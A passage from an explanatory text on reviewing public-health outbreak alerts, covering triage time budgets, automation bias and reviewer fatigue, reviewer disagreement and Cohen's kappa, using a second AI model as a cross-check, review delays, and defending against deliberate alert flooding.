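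Another remedy is to check alerts in two stages. A five-minute check for data errors on all 40 alerts takes 200 minutes. That leaves 160 minutes, enough to spend ten more on each of 16 alerts. If the quick check can safely close the other 24, no alerts are left waiting.

The team could also group repeated alerts. If the Ontario proportions held, about 11 of the 40 would be new and 29 would continue earlier ones. At fifteen minutes for each new alert and five for each continuing one, checking them all would take a little over five hours. Staff may dismiss a growing outbreak as something they have already checked, so a continuing alert should return to the top of the list when its count rises or it spreads to another hospital.

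### When reviewers trust the model too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Fatigue can have the opposite effect, leading staff to dismiss alerts without reading them. The table shows both effects on the earlier 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are real.

| What the reviewer does | Real alerts passed on | False alarms passed on | PPV |
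|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every alert | 45 | 498 | 8.3% |
| Accepts half unread and examines the rest | 47.5 | 5,224 | 0.9% |
| Dismisses half unread and examines the rest | 22.5 | 249 | 8.3% |

A supervisor would soon notice the reviewer in the second row, because more than 5,000 false alarms would reach the next stage. The third reviewer is more dangerous, because they miss more than half of the real events but have the same PPV as the careful first reviewer. A department that judges its staff by PPV alone could even prefer the third reviewer to the first, since the third works twice as fast.

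There is little direct evidence of automation bias in outbreak surveillance. In Ontario, agencies that regarded syndromic data as a primary source were much more likely to respond to an alert in the first year. But this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded "watchful waiting", or checking the data again the next day. Trust in the data may therefore have led staff to pay more attention to alerts but not to take further action.

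One safeguard is to have the reviewer read the raw records and write down a judgement before seeing the model's score. Another is to mix in test alerts with known answers, some based on past outbreaks, and to reveal which alerts are tests before anyone outside the team acts. Ten simulated outbreaks a month would take two and a half hours to review. After a year, the results would give an estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity with a standard error of about three percentage points. Real outbreaks are far too rare to give an estimate this precise. The tests also give staff occasional practice at finding outbreaks, which might help against fatigue.

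Some evidence suggests that staff check alerts less thoroughly as their workload grows. In the second part of the Ontario trial, which included a severe influenza season, the agencies logged about 195 alerts a month, up from 76. The share that staff checked for data errors fell from 24% to 10%. Fatigue may explain the drop, but there are other possible explanations. An ice storm had disrupted the data in the first year and may have made staff unusually watchful, and the novelty of the protocol may have worn off. Since checking for missing or duplicate records follows fixed rules, a department could have software do it every time and leave staff free for judgements that need a person.

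### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. On 8 April 2014, the Marseille system raised two alarms about *E. coli* with very similar patterns of resistance. Staff found no common strain in either case, but classed one alarm as true and the other as false. The counts of true species alarms also differ within the paper. Its text lists six as confirmed, but its table lists nine as true, including three for which the investigators found no link between patients. The positive predictive value is 29% by the first count and 43% by the second.

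The disagreement in Ontario was larger. In the first year, agencies without the protocol recorded that 79% of their alerts warranted public health action, while those with it recorded 3%. The next year, the figures were 38% and 29%. The records were unreliable, because 19% of the answers were missing, and in 38% of the cases where staff had answered that no response was warranted, they still described one. The researchers stopped using the answers and relied on the written notes, though they suspected staff had copied and pasted some of those.

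Clear definitions would remove some of this variation. "True" could mean that investigators found a common source, and "unexplained" could be a separate category. Departments can also have two people judge a sample of alerts independently. *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease* describes using this method to check AI extractions. Two annotators independently read the same 20 outbreak reports, then discussed their differences until they agreed on a standard for judging the model.

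Simple percentages exaggerate how well reviewers agree when almost every alert is false. Two people who each pass on 5% of alerts at random will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both dismiss nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 for two reviewers who classify at random and 1 for perfect agreement. Two researchers who classified the Ontario notes scored 0.70, which is respectable, but they still had disagreements to resolve.

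An AI system could be the second reader if its mistakes differ from the first reader's. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models extracted data from studies with about 80% accuracy, while two different models were right 94% of the time when they agreed. The rate of invented facts fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. A department could likewise send disagreements to a senior epidemiologist, though extracting a number from a study is easier than judging an outbreak. The review also found that models performed markedly worse on texts in languages other than English, a serious limitation for global surveillance.

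### Delay and deliberate flooding

Every stage of checking takes time. If alarms are reviewed at a weekly meeting, each one waits three or four days on average before anyone discusses it, and the data may already be old. Two Marseille alarms dated 7 January 2014 concerned bacteria from the weeks of 25 November and 28 October, six and ten weeks earlier. Both were false, but a real outbreak could have spread through several wards in that time. In Ontario, alerts from the trial's own algorithm reached agencies about a week late because of how data had to travel to the researchers.

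Some delay is deliberate. Ontario staff answered a third of all alerts with watchful waiting, and many said they would not take an alert seriously until it recurred. Waiting is reasonable for influenza, since chance peaks often vanish the next day, but it would delay the response to anthrax by a day. A department can set a different time limit for each kind of alert. In Marseille, for example, an alert for a suspected carbapenem-resistant infection should go straight to the laboratory, while one for a small rise in a common species can wait for the meeting. For urgent alerts, staff can also call the hospital and request tests at the same time.

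Because staff have time to read only some alerts, someone who wanted to hide a real event could cause many false ones, as in the attacks on network detectors described earlier. If the team received 40 false alerts on top of its usual 40, it could still read only 24, and its chance of reading any particular real alert would fall from 60% to 30%.

Grouping alerts is again a good defence. If all the extra alerts came from one account and the team investigated them together in 15 minutes, it could still read 23 of the usual 40, or about 58%. But a real outbreak at one hospital can also produce dozens of alerts from a single source, so the team must investigate the group rather than mute it. An attacker who used many accounts would be harder to contain, which is another reason to verify who sends the data.
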